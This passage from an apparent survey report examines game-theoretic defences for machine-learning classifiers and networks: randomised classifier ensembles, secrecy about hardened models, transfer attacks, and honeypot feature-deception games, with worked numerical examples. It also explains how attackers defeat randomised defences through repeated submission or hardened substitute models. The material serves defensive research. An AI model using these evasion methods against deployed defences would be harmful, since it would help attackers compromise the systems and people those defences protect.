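If acceptance is worth $80 to an applicant, raising the pass mark to 64 only returns the lender to accepting everyone who scores 56 or more. If it is worth $20, the lender turns away qualified applicants with scores of 60 and 61. Only the ratio of value to cost matters here, and the lender could estimate that ratio without knowing either amount, for example from how many scores cluster just above the pass mark.

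An average ratio isn't enough if applicants differ. With the same pass mark, a fraudster who can easily raise their score gets in, while a qualified applicant who can't is rejected. The games also assume that everyone finds and makes their best response, but a qualified applicant with a score of 60 who doesn't know that scores can be raised will be rejected.

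## Does it help a defender to randomise or keep its choice secret?

A defender can try to escape the kind of cycle seen in the simulated spam game by training several classifiers and picking one at random for each input. The attacker must then prepare the input without knowing which one will classify it. A defender can also use a single classifier and keep its type secret.

### Why a fixed choice may not be stable

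*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Half of all objects belong to class A and have a feature value of 0. The other half belong to class B and have a value of −1 or +1, equally often. The attacker can move any value by up to 1 without penalty. The defender has two classifiers. The left-hand one labels values below −½ as B, the right-hand one labels values above ½ as B, and each labels all other values as A.

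The attacker moves every B object to 0, where both classifiers call it A. The A objects can go to either side, with these error rates:

| | A objects move to −1 | A objects move to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender uses the left-hand classifier | 100% | 50% |
| Defender uses the right-hand classifier | 50% | 100% |

As in the honeypot game with two machines, one side can always gain by switching, so there is no equilibrium in *pure strategies*, where each side makes a definite choice. If both sides choose by tossing a coin, the error rate is 75% and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

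Meunier and colleagues proved that when both sides can randomise, adversarial-example games have at least an approximate equilibrium, in which the defender could gain at most a tiny amount by changing strategy. The result requires the loss to be bounded and to meet a mild continuity condition, which neural networks with continuous activation functions satisfy. If the defender chooses from a finite list of classifiers, there is an exact equilibrium.

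Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, had already shown that a much larger set of games has no pure equilibrium. Their theorem covers two classes whose objects can appear anywhere in the feature space. It also requires a penalty on the attacker's changes, either per object changed or by distance moved. Under such a penalty, the attacker changes only objects close enough to the classifier's boundary to cross it. Suppose the penalty is per object and the attacker moves all the nearby A objects across. The strip they came from now contains only B objects, so the defender should relabel it as B, but the old attack is then no longer the best one.

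If changes are free, a pure equilibrium can exist. In one example, the attacker pushes every object as far as possible towards the boundary, and the defender can do no better than leave the boundary where it is.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that no fixed classifier can withstand every attack. That may well be true. The lack of an equilibrium means that the attacker gains from seeing the classifier before choosing an attack, but a defender who has to commit first may still have a best fixed classifier.

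### What a mixture gains when attacks have a cost

Pinot and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed classifier h₁, some random mixture does better. To build it, the defender works out the best attack on h₁, finds the classifier h₂ that does best against this attack, and then uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. Suppose the attacker gains 1 from each error and loses λ for each object it changes. Its net gain is lower against the mixture than against h₁ alone whenever α is less than 1 and greater than both λ and 1 − λ.

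Suppose λ is 0.4 and α is 0.8. Against h₁ alone, the attacker gains 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 by moving a nearby object across the boundary. Against the mixture, the same attack fools only h₁ and gains 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Using h₂ creates some new weaknesses, but an attack that fools only h₂ would gain 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the attacker has no reason to try it. If changes were free (λ = 0), the theorem would require α to be above 1, so it doesn't cover that case.

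To test the idea, Pinot and colleagues combined an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with an ordinary one trained on attacks against the first. The mixture used the adversarially trained classifier with 80% probability and the other with 20%. Under attack, it classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained classifier alone.

This result did not last. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers reduces the error rate under attack. Let e₁ and e₂ be the classifiers' separate error rates, and let s be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same change. Mixing helps only if s is greater than the difference between e₁ and e₂. An even mixture is then best, and its error rate is

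(e₁ + e₂ − s) / 2.

A defender might have two classifiers, with error rates of 60% and 50% when an attacker targets them, and each one's error rate might be lower by an amount s when the attacker targets the other. If s is 30 percentage points, choosing between them at random with equal probability brings the error rate down to 40%. If s is only 8 points, the defender should always use the better classifier. In practice, s is hard to raise, because a change that fools one model often fools another.

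Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that an attacker could fool the second classifier in Pinot and colleagues' mixture on every image. Even if no change ever fooled both classifiers, an attacker could target the first one on the 58% of images where it is vulnerable and succeed 80% of the time. On the other 42%, the attacker could target the second classifier and succeed 20% of the time. The mixture's accuracy under attack could therefore be at most about 45%, ten points below the reported figure, so the attack in the original test must have missed better options. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, an earlier paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag, had already presented a stronger attack that broke the defence.

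Meunier and colleagues report a smaller gain. Their mixtures of adversarially trained networks were just over one percentage point more accurate on attacked CIFAR-10 images than a single such network. Training took four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

### When a fixed classifier does as well

In the example with classes A and B, the defender does better by labelling everything A than by tossing a coin. Its error rate is then 50% whatever the attacker does, compared with 75% for the coin toss.

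Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that with two classes, any random classifier can be replaced by a fixed one that does at least as well under attack, if the attacker faces a limit on changes but no cost. A random classifier gives each input some probability of the label B. The defender can turn it into a fixed classifier by choosing a threshold and labelling an input B whenever this probability is above it. Under attack, the random classifier's error rate is never below the average error rate of these fixed classifiers over all thresholds, so at least one of them does as well or better.

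In the example, the random classifier labels an input B half the time if its value is below −½ or above ½, and never otherwise. Applying a threshold below ½ to this probability labels both outer regions B, which lets the attacker cause an error on every object. A higher threshold labels everything A, for an error rate of 50%. The random classifier's error rate is 75%, the average of the two.

This result is compatible with Pinot and colleagues' theorem because their attacker is penalised for changes. It assumes that the defender can use the resulting fixed classifier, which may be more complicated than the original ones. In another example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, no linear classifier gets the error rate below 1/3, but choosing between two of them by coin toss lowers it to 1/4.

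When there are only two classes, a fixed weighted vote among several classifiers can always match a random choice among them. But voting requires running every classifier on every input, while a random choice requires running only one. Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore recommend random mixtures mainly to save computation. They report that mixtures trained with their method, BARRE, were about as robust as voting methods and used a fraction of the computation.

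With more than two classes, randomising can be better than any fixed classifier, however complicated. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, place five objects of different classes in a ring, so that an attacker can make any two neighbours look identical. A fixed classifier can protect an object only by leaving both its neighbours open to attack, so it protects at most two of the five and has an error rate of at least 60%. When an input could be either of two neighbours, a random classifier can choose between their labels with a coin toss. It then labels each object correctly half the time, for an error rate of 50%.

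In other artificial datasets, randomising gives an advantage of nearly 50 points. This advantage can arise only if the conflicts between objects have certain structures, such as a ring of more than three objects. It is unclear how often real data have enough of this structure to matter, and a detector that only separates "malicious" from "harmless" has just two classes.

### Attackers who can try again

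These error rates assume that the attacker gets one attempt per input. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who keeps submitting the same input until it works. If a random classifier labels the input correctly with probability p each time, it does so N times in a row with probability

pᴺ.

Suppose an input fools one of two classifiers, and the defender tosses a coin to choose between them for every submission. An attacker who submits the same input five times has about a 97% chance of getting it through at least once. A fixed classifier gives the same answer each time, so resubmitting the input doesn't help the attacker.

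Resubmitting is often easy for phishers, but not for a fraudster who loses an account after every failure. A defender can also pick a classifier at random and keep it for a while, but an attacker who can send test inputs may then find out which one is in use.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness protects against an attacker with full access to the model and only one attempt. They compared three published defences with versions that reused the same random numbers for every input. Reusing the numbers made almost no difference for two of the defences. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% when it alternated between two. Fresh noise helped, but most of the protection came from the noise removal. Fresh noise may have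 made successful inputs harder for the attack to find without making them any rarer.

It is easy to overestimate a randomised defence, because an input built for one random draw may fail on the next. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends building inputs that work across many draws and checking that the attack succeeds with the randomness switched off. A huge number of possible draws isn't much protection, since an input that works for a moderate number of them often works for the rest.

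### Hiding whether a model is hardened

A defender who can't list every possible attack can still list the known ones and solve the resulting game. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) does this with a table of established attacks and defences. Linear programming finds the equilibrium quickly, but the solution offers no guarantee against attacks missing from the table.

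Fenaux and colleagues used small tables of this kind to study secrecy. Their defender chooses between an ordinary model and a *hardened* one, built to resist attacks. The attacker uses a transfer attack, and its substitute model can also be ordinary or hardened.

The payoffs come from nine transfer attacks and 181 image classifiers, 18 of which served as substitutes. These are the average error rates over all nine attacks, with a hardened substitute of middling robustness:

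| Data | Target | No attack | Ordinary substitute | Hardened substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardened | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | Hardened | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

On average, attackers did better when the substitute matched the target. But on ImageNet, two of the weakest attacks did slightly better against hardened targets when they used an ordinary substitute. In a further test with ten hardened substitutes, a substitute's robustness had no consistent effect.

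For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the attacker's payoffs, again in percent of images misclassified, are:

| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary substitute | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Hardened substitute | 34.84 | 36.41 |

The game has no pure equilibrium, meaning no pair of fixed choices that neither side would want to change. If the attacker uses an ordinary substitute model, the defender prefers a hardened target. The attacker should then switch to a hardened substitute, against which an ordinary target does slightly better. If the defender switches back to an ordinary target, the attacker should return to an ordinary substitute.

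Let q be the probability that the defender uses the ordinary model. To leave the attacker indifferent between the substitutes, q has to satisfy

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q).

This simplifies to 29.72q = 6.40, so q is 21.53%. Either substitute then gives the attacker 36.07. The same calculation for the attacker gives a 5.28% chance of using the ordinary substitute.

Even a defender under constant attack can have reason to use an ordinary model, because ordinary models make fewer mistakes to begin with. When the attacker uses a hardened substitute, the attack adds 10.6 points to the ordinary models' error rate and only 8.1 to the hardened models'. But the hardened models start 4.1 points higher, so they still end up with the higher error rate.

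### What secrecy is worth

Fenaux and colleagues compared this result with a Stackelberg game, in which the defender reveals its choice before the attacker chooses a substitute. The attacker gets 58.16 points if the defender reveals an ordinary model and 36.41 if it reveals a hardened one. The defender therefore always uses the hardened model, and does 0.34 points worse than in the secret game. They concluded that transparency can harm security.

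That conclusion depends on what the defender reveals. In the paper's Stackelberg game, the defender can announce only a definite choice. Suppose it instead announced that it uses the ordinary model 21.53% of the time, and kept each draw secret. The attacker would still get 36.07 with either substitute. Announcing equilibrium probabilities does no harm in any zero-sum game with an equilibrium, because they already allow for the other side's best response. The defender's loss comes entirely from revealing which model it has chosen.

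A defender who randomises has to keep the draws secret. If the attacker learned each draw in time to match it, the average payoff would be 0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 41.09. For the defender, this is five points worse than the secret mixture and worse than openly using the hardened model every time.

Across the nine attacks and two datasets, revealing the choice harmed the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, which is more realistic, revealing the choice harmed the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet averages include only 17 hardened targets, so differences this small could easily change with a slightly different selection of models.

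Keeping a model's parameters secret can help much more. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 14 percentage points more accurate under attack when the attacker didn't know its parameters.

In the same data, the choice of substitute had a larger effect. Researchers usually measure transfer attacks with ordinary substitutes only. On CIFAR-10, the best such attack added 4.61 points to the hardened models' error rate, while the best attack with a hardened substitute added 17.19, which is 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, allowing hardened substitutes multiplied the attack's effect by 2.15 when both sides played their best strategies. A company that tested its hardened model only with ordinary substitutes could therefore believe the model was much safer than it was.

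This also suggests that secrecy may help the defender more in practice than in the game. Disclosure does little harm in the game because the attacker already expects a hardened model most of the time. An attacker who always uses ordinary substitutes, as most published tests do, would do much worse against a hardened CIFAR-10 model. The defender could lose up to 12.6 points by telling this attacker that the model is hardened. But that advantage lasts only until attackers try a hardened substitute.

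### When an announcement helps

If attacks have a cost, the game is no longer zero-sum, and the defender can even benefit from being open about its choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) formally justifies randomising in such games. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021), the attacker chooses how often to attack, and the defender chooses how often to use the more robust of two classifiers. Under certain conditions, there is exactly one equilibrium in which both sides randomise. The defender mixes the classifiers so that an attack's expected gain equals its cost, which makes the attacker indifferent between attacking and doing nothing.

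Consider an invented example in which an attack costs half of what a success is worth:

| | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 94% | 10% |
| Hardened model | 86% | 60% |

If both models cost the same to run, the defender uses the ordinary model 20% of the time in equilibrium, so exactly half of attacks succeed. The attacker alters about 14% of inputs. At that rate both models are 82.4% accurate, so the defender has no reason to prefer either.

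This equilibrium assumes the two sides choose at the same time. Suppose the defender instead announces that it will use the ordinary model only 19% of the time, and attackers believe it. An attack would succeed 49.5% of the time, which is no longer enough to cover its cost. Attackers who care only about profit would stop, and the defender's accuracy would rise to 87.5%.

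## When can a defender make decoys indistinguishable from real machines?

A defender with honeypots on a network also needs to hide which machines are real. In 2020, Miah, Gutierrez and colleagues modelled this problem as a game in *Concealing Cyber-Decoys using Two-Sided Feature Deception Games*. The chapter in Bao and colleagues extends that work and calls the model the *Feature Selection Game*.

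### How the game works

Every machine has n features, each either 0 or 1. The features of each real machine are drawn at random from one probability distribution and those of each honeypot from another, and both players know the two distributions. The defender sees the whole network and may change one feature of one machine, at a cost. The intruder then sees the resulting network and attacks one machine.

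The intruder sees what the machines look like but not which are real or what the defender changed. Situations that a player can't tell apart form an *information set*. With one real machine, one honeypot and one binary feature, there are four possible networks but only three information sets: both machines show 0, both show 1, or they differ. The last set contains two networks because either the real machine or the honeypot could be the one showing 1.

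As in the earlier honeypot game, the intruder gains a real machine's value by attacking it and loses a honeypot's value by attacking that instead. The defender's payoff is the opposite, minus the cost of any change. The defender's strategy is a set of probabilities d(x, j), one for each possible change j (including no change) to each possible network x. The best strategy solves

minimise over d: Σ over information sets I of [ max over machines i of G(I, i) ] + expected cost of changes,

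where

G(I, i) = Σ P(x) · d(x, j) · U(x, j, i), over every network x and change j that lead to I.

P(x) is the probability that chance draws network x, and U is what the intruder gains by attacking machine i. The maximum is there because the intruder picks the most profitable machine in each information set. (The chapter's version has a separate yes-or-no variable for each of the intruder's options. The two versions are equivalent because the intruder's gain is always the defender's loss.)

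### One real machine and one honeypot

The values and costs here are again those of the chapter's illustration: 10 and 3 for the real machine, 5 and 1 for the honeypot. Suppose that the real machine always looks modern and the honeypot always looks obsolete. These are the defender's options (the calculation is this report's own):

| Defender's action | What the intruder sees | Intruder's expected gain | Cost of the change | Defender's loss |
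|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | One modern, one obsolete | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Makes the honeypot look modern | Two modern | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Makes the real machine look obsolete | Two obsolete | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |

When the machines look the same, the intruder can only guess, and gains ½ × 10 − ½ × 5 = 2.5 on average. The defender should always change the honeypot, because the intruder would recognise any pair left unaltered.

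A change reduces the loss from 10 to 2.5, so it is worth making only if it costs less than 7.5. If the defender can't change either feature, the loss stays at 10 even if they use game theory.

In the first section, the defender swapped the two machines' looks half the time and had a loss of 4.5. Copying one machine's look onto the other costs less because it requires only one change, on the machine that costs less to alter.

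### When the difference is only a tendency

Real machines and honeypots can each look either modern or obsolete. In the chapter's example, both kinds of machine show each value half the time, so the intruder learns nothing from the feature and gains 2.5 even when the defender disguises nothing. The defender should change nothing, because the intruder can always guess and no disguise can reduce that gain further.

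Between these extremes, the result depends on the gap g between how often real machines look modern and how often honeypots do. The same calculation gives:

- defender's loss without deception: 2.5 + 7.5g
- defender's loss with the best deception: 2.5 + g × cost of the cheaper change, if that cost is below 7.5

For example, suppose 90% of real machines and 10% of honeypots look modern, so g is 0.8. Only the real machine looks modern in 81% of networks, and only the honeypot does in 1%. The defender makes the honeypot look modern too in 80 of those 81 percentage points, which leaves 1% of networks where only the real machine looks modern. When just one machine looks modern, it is then equally likely to be the real machine or the honeypot, so the intruder can't learn anything from the difference. The defender loses 3.3, compared with 8.5 without deception.

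Deception is therefore most valuable when the machines are easiest to tell apart, provided that the defender can afford the change.

### How far apart are the two distributions?

With several features, the defender needs to measure the difference between two distributions by the changes needed to remove it. The chapter uses the *earth mover's distance*, which treats each distribution as piles of earth, one pile per combination of features. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other. Moving all the earth between two combinations that differ in one feature takes one unit of work, and moving half of it takes half a unit. With a single feature, the distance is the gap g.

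Suppose honeypots always show 00. If real machines always show 01, the earth mover's distance is 1, and if they always show 11, it is 2. The total variation distance, which sets the limit on an observer's accuracy, is 1 in both cases because the intruder can tell the machines apart perfectly. But a single change can hide the difference only in the first case. The chapter therefore constrains the earth mover's distance so that probability moves only between combinations that the defender's permitted changes can reach.

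Bao and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 sets of distributions for their simulations. In most sets, the distributions for real machines and honeypots were similar, so the simulations used a balanced sample of 100 sets, with ten in each 0.1-wide interval of distance between the two distributions.

### Is it enough to change the honeypots?

Most network administrators would rather not change real machines. The simulations compared *one-sided deception*, in which the defender can change only decoys, with two-sided deception, in which the defender can change real machines too. In the settings below, the real machine is worth 1 and each machine has two features.

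When changing the honeypot cost about as much overall as changing the real machine, one-sided deception was nearly as good as two-sided deception, which had a small advantage when the distributions were far apart. Both were much better than no deception, especially at those larger distances.

In the simulations, the defender did worse when honeypots were worth half as much as the real machine than when they were worth the same. This matches the two-machine calculation, in which an intruder who can only guess gains 0.25 on average when the honeypot is worth 0.5, and nothing when it is worth 1.

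Two-sided deception became less useful as the cost of changing the real machine rose. In the most expensive setting, changing one of the real machine's features cost 1, as much as losing the machine, while changing the honeypot's features cost 0.1 and 0.2. The defender then relied on changing the honeypot.

So far, this supports the administrators. The result was very different when some features couldn't be changed at all.

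### When different features are fixed on each side

The chapter tested two arrangements in which each machine had one feature that cost 0.1 to change and one that could not be changed. When the same feature was fixed on both machines, the defender could do little against a rational intruder if the distributions were far apart. When a different feature was fixed on each machine, two-sided deception helped a great deal.

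An invented example shows why. The real machine always shows 11. The honeypot differs from it in exactly one feature, which is the first feature half the time and the second the other half. Both machines are worth 1, so an intruder who can't tell them apart gains nothing on average. Without deception, the defender loses 1. With it, the losses are:

| Features that can't be changed | Defender can change only the honeypot | Defender can change either machine |
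|---|---|---|
| The second feature, on both machines | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| The first on the honeypot, the second on the real machine | 0.55 | 0.10 |

In the first row, the defender can hide a difference in the first feature for 0.1 but can't hide one in the second, and so loses the machine when the second feature differs. The average is 0.55, and being able to change the real machine doesn't help. In the second row, a defender who can change only the honeypot can't hide a difference in the first feature. A defender who can change either machine can always make the two match, by changing the real machine's first feature when the first feature differs and the honeypot's second feature when the second differs.

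A defender can remove a difference between a decoy and a real machine by changing either one, so the difference is permanent only if the feature is fixed on both. Two-sided deception, which changes both machines, can therefore succeed even when changing either machine alone would leave a difference. For example, a honeypot may be unable to answer as fast as a real server, but the defender could slow the server down.

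Differences in cost have a similar but weaker effect. In five further settings, the average cost of changing the two features was 0.2 on each machine, but the split ranged from 0.2 for each feature to 0 for one and 0.4 for the other. The feature with the lower cost on one machine had the higher cost on the other. The more the costs differed, the greater the advantage of two-sided deception, except when the machines were already similar. In the invented example, a defender who can change only the honeypot loses 0.2 in all five settings. A defender who can change either machine always picks the change with the lower cost, and loses 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.

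### More features to hide

The advantage of two-sided deception over one-sided deception also grew with the number of features, because the defender had more changes to choose from. But the defender did worse overall with more features, because the game still allowed only one change.

This limit quickly becomes severe as the number of features grows. Suppose the real machine shows 1 for every feature, and the honeypot shows 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently for each feature. The defender can make the machines match only if they differ in at most one feature. With n features, the probability of this is (n + 1)/2ⁿ, which is 75% for two features, 31% for four and about 1% for ten.

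The poor result with many features therefore comes partly from the game's rules. A real defender could change several features and would be limited mainly by the total cost. In the original example, where each honeypot change costs 1, seven changes would still be worth making because they would cost 7 and save 7.5.

### Intruders who don't expect deception

The simulations also included a naive intruder, who knows how real machines and honeypots usually look but assumes that nobody has altered them. Deception worked much better against this intruder than against a rational one. Two-sided deception helped most against the naive intruder when the distributions were similar, and against a rational intruder when they were far apart.

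The two-machine example reproduces this pattern. These are the defender's losses, with the original values and costs, when either machine can be changed:

| Share that looks modern: real machines / honeypots | No deception | Best deception against a rational intruder | Best deception against a naive intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 4.0 | 2.7 | −1.0 (a gain) |
| 90% / 10% | 8.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
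| 100% / 0% | 10.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

When exactly one machine looks modern, the naive intruder attacks it. If both machines look modern, the defender can send the intruder to the honeypot with one change, by making the real machine look obsolete. If both look obsolete, making the honeypot look modern has the same effect. When the machines always differ, one change can only make them match, so the naive intruder has to guess and does as well as a rational intruder.

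A rational intruder would notice that modern-looking machines are now often honeypots, so the gain in the first row lasts only while the intruder trusts appearances. A defender who doesn't know which kind of intruder to expect can use the strategy for a rational one, which keeps the average loss in that row to at most 2.7 whatever the intruder does.

### What the game leaves out

Binary features suit a port that is open or closed, but not a response time. Bao and colleagues point out that the model could include more values and more changes, but this would enlarge a model that is already hard to solve. A set of k machines with n features each can form 2ᵏⁿ possible networks. Two machines with two features make 16, but 40 machines with two features make about 10²⁴, so planning for a network of realistic size requires other models.

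The assumption that both players know the distributions probably favours the intruder. A defender can survey the machines on the network, but an intruder has to learn what this defender's honeypots look like, perhaps by attacking some. But the intruder in the game sees a fixed set of features only once, while a real intruder can send more queries and may find a feature that the defender didn't think to disguise.

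In the simulations, the best strategy also depends on the cost of changing features, but these costs are assumed rather than measured on real servers. The clearest practical advice from the simulations concerns features that are impossible to change, because a defender can often identify those without estimating a cost.

### Can a working machine pass for a honeypot?

Two-sided deception predates the Feature Selection Game. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) describes earlier games in which a defender can, at a cost, make normal systems look like honeypots and honeypots look like normal systems. In those games a machine only had to appear real or fake, whereas in the Feature Selection Game it has specific features, each with its own cost.

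Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues (2024), in *WiP*, planned to add signs of well-known honeypots to working machines so that cautious intruders would leave. A sign deters only someone who understands it, so they looked for open-source honeypots that intruders were likely to know and that existing tools or methods could recognise.

GasPot is a decoy that imitates a fuel tank gauge. It responded faster than real gauges, originally supported only five of their protocol's commands, and used Linux line endings. One study used signs like these to find 17 GasPots on the internet, while the search engine Shodan's automatic honeypot score detected only nine.

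Some of these signs would be much harder to copy onto a real gauge than others. Changing the line endings might be easy if no other software depended on them. Dropping commands could stop the operators from doing their jobs, and nothing can make slow hardware respond faster. A defender would have to choose signs that don't interfere with the machine's work, and these may be too few to convince an intruder.

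Intruders may also misjudge which machines are honeypots. In a study of honeypots for industrial systems, about 30% of the machines that Shodan's score classified as honeypots were not honeypots. An intruder who relies on the score already avoids some real machines by mistake, and a defender could try to cause more of these mistakes. But an obsolete operating system, which is typical of some honeypots, might attract a careless intruder instead of deterring one. Landsborough and colleagues describe a prototype in progress and report no trials, so their paper is better evidence that the idea can be built than that it works.

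### Adding honeypots instead of changing real machines

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* that earlier models let the defender adjust every machine, even though real machines have to do their normal work. In their game, an attacker sees only whether a machine looks active or quiet. Real machines look active with a fixed probability γ. The defender chooses how many honeypots to add and how often they look active. Making a honeypot look active has an extra cost.

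In the following invented example, half of the real machines look active. An attack costs the intruder 2, and the table shows what else each kind of target is worth:

| Target | Intruder's gain before the cost of attacking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Active real machine | 22 | 20 |
| Quiet real machine | 12 | 10 |
| Active honeypot | −18 | −20 |
| Quiet honeypot | −8 | −10 |

If making a honeypot look active costs the defender 1, the formulas in Xu and colleagues give three kinds of equilibrium:

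| Honeypots as a share of all machines | What honeypots do | What the intruder attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | All look active | Everything |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Some look active | All quiet machines and half of the active ones |
| Above 1/2 | Fewer look active | No quiet machines and about 6% of the active ones |

When honeypots make up one third of the network, there are as many active honeypots as active real machines, so attacking an active machine gains nothing on average. At one half, the same is true of quiet machines. Adding more honeypots beyond that point doesn't reduce the attack rate further, but the defender still has to maintain them.

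The best share of honeypots is always next to one of the two thresholds. If each honeypot costs 2 to maintain, the defender's net loss per real machine, after subtracting gains from attacks on honeypots, is 17 without honeypots, 9.5 with a share just below one third, 5.5 just below one half and 2.6 just above one half. A defender who mainly wants to study intruders might still prefer a share just below one half, since few intruders attack anything when the share is higher.

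These results show that a defender can protect real machines without changing them, but must run about as many honeypots as real machines. The game has only one feature, though, and honeypots can imitate it perfectly. If honeypots also had a fixed feature that no real machine shared, the intruder could ignore them all, and adding more would not help.

The sharp thresholds also assume that the intruder knows the share of honeypots and the value of γ. Xu and colleagues simulated players who learn only the other side's strategy, by responding to how often it has chosen each action so far. They proved that this learning leads to the equilibrium if the defender keeps the share of honeypots slightly away from the threshold, at which more than one equilibrium is possible.

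### When the cost of lying reveals the truth

In the games above, a change either makes two machines match or it doesn't. By contrast, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, study a deceiver who can exaggerate by any amount. One of their examples is an attacker who sends a drone false satellite signals about the drone's position.

The true state θ is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely in the numerical examples. The deceiver knows θ and reports a number r. The observer then chooses an action a, which is an estimate of θ. Each side wants to minimise its cost:

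- observer: (a − θ)²
- deceiver: (a − θ − b)² + k(r − θ)²

The observer wants to estimate the true value accurately, while the deceiver wants the estimate to be too high by b. The cost of lying rises with the square of the exaggeration, at a rate set by k.

The observer knows that the deceiver exaggerates, so it corrects the report. With b = 1/8 and k = 0.1, a deceiver whose true state is 0.25 reports about 0.88, and the observer correctly infers 0.25. The deceiver gains nothing from exaggerating but can't stop, because a lower report would lead the observer to infer a state below the true one. Zhang and Zhu call a range of states where this happens an *undeceivable region*.

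Reports can't exceed 1, so deceivers with high states run out of room to exaggerate. Those deceivers all report 1, and the observer can no longer work out the exact state. This is the *deceivable region*. The undeceivable region can't extend beyond

θ̂ = 1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b)).

For b = 1/8, the formula gives these limits:

| Cost of lying, k | Upper limit of the undeceivable region |
|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.06 |
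| 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.88 |

The actual boundary can be lower. Zhang and Zhu give an equilibrium for k = 1/64 in which every deceiver reports 1, so the observer never learns the exact state.

Higher costs help the observer in both this game and the Feature Selection Game, but for different reasons. When the cost is above 7.5, the honeypot defender stops disguising the machines, and the intruder sees them as they are. Zhang and Zhu's deceiver still lies when the cost is high, but tells a different lie for each true state, so the observer can work out the state from the lie.

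The limits in the table don't apply directly to honeypots. Zhang and Zhu's deceiver always wants a slightly higher estimate, whereas a defender using honeypots wants the intruder to overrate honeypots and underrate real machines. The game is a better model of exaggerating a single quantity, such as a server's apparent importance.

The observer can also investigate. In the example with k = 1/64, the deceiver can word the report of 1 in two ways, one for states below ¼ and one for states above it. This doesn't hurt the deceiver, because b is small enough that the two sides' interests partly agree. The observer then gathers evidence about which half of the indicated range contains the true state. Evidence that is right 90% of the time cuts the observer's expected loss from about 0.04 to 0.02. Zhang and Zhu don't account for the effort or risk of gathering evidence, so an intruder who might set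 off an alarm with every probe might reasonably decide not to investigate.

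## How does a defender plan deception for a large network or an unknown attacker?

The Feature Selection Game is too large to solve for a network of 40 machines, and the defender in that game already knows what the intruder wants. Shi, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) address both difficulties in *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem*. Their defender first learns from past attacks which features attract intruders, then works out how each machine should appear.

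### Choosing how each machine appears

In the Feature Deception Problem, every feature has an *actual value*, which stays fixed, and an *observed value*, which the defender can set. For example, a Linux server can answer probes the way Windows does. The damage from an attack on machine i is uᵢ, whatever its observed values are.

Each observed value has to stay within a feasible range around the actual one. For example, a defender can delay a server's replies by a few seconds, but a longer delay would look odd. Rules can also link features, since a machine that appears to run Linux can't plausibly offer ActiveX, a Windows technology. As in Lowd and Meek's formula, each unit of change to a feature has a fixed cost, and the total cost over all machines has to stay within a budget.

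The intruder sees only the observed values, xᵢ, and attacks one machine. A function f scores how attractive each machine looks, and the intruder attacks machine i with probability

f(xᵢ) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ), where usually f(x) = exp(w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ).

Suppose the defender loses 0.8 if the intruder attacks a database server and 0.1 if the intruder attacks a mail server. If the servers' scores are equal, the intruder attacks each half the time, and the expected loss is 0.45. If the defender doubles the mail server's score, the intruder attacks it two times in three, and the expected loss falls to ⅔ × 0.1 + ⅓ × 0.8 = 0.33. Halving the database server's score would have the same effect, so the defender should choose the change with the lower cost. Making both changes lowers the expected loss to 0.24. The expected loss can approach 0.1 but never reach it, because this intruder always has some chance of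 attacking the database server.

### Learning what intruders prefer

With the exponential score, the defender can work out the weights by comparing how often intruders attack different machines. If two machines differ only in that one appears to run Windows, and intruders attack it twice as often as the other, the weight of Windows is ln 2, or about 0.69. The defender can collect these data on a separate network of honeypots, where attacks do no damage.

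Shi and colleagues proved that m different configurations of the network are enough to learn m weights. To get every score right within a factor of 1 + ε, with probability 1 − δ, the defender needs to observe a number of attacks on each configuration proportional to

α⁴m⁴ / (ρε²) × log(nm/δ).

Here n is the number of machines, and ρ is the intruder's lowest probability of attacking any one of them. The number α is high if the configurations make it hard to separate the effects of different features, and at most 1 if each configuration isolates one feature.

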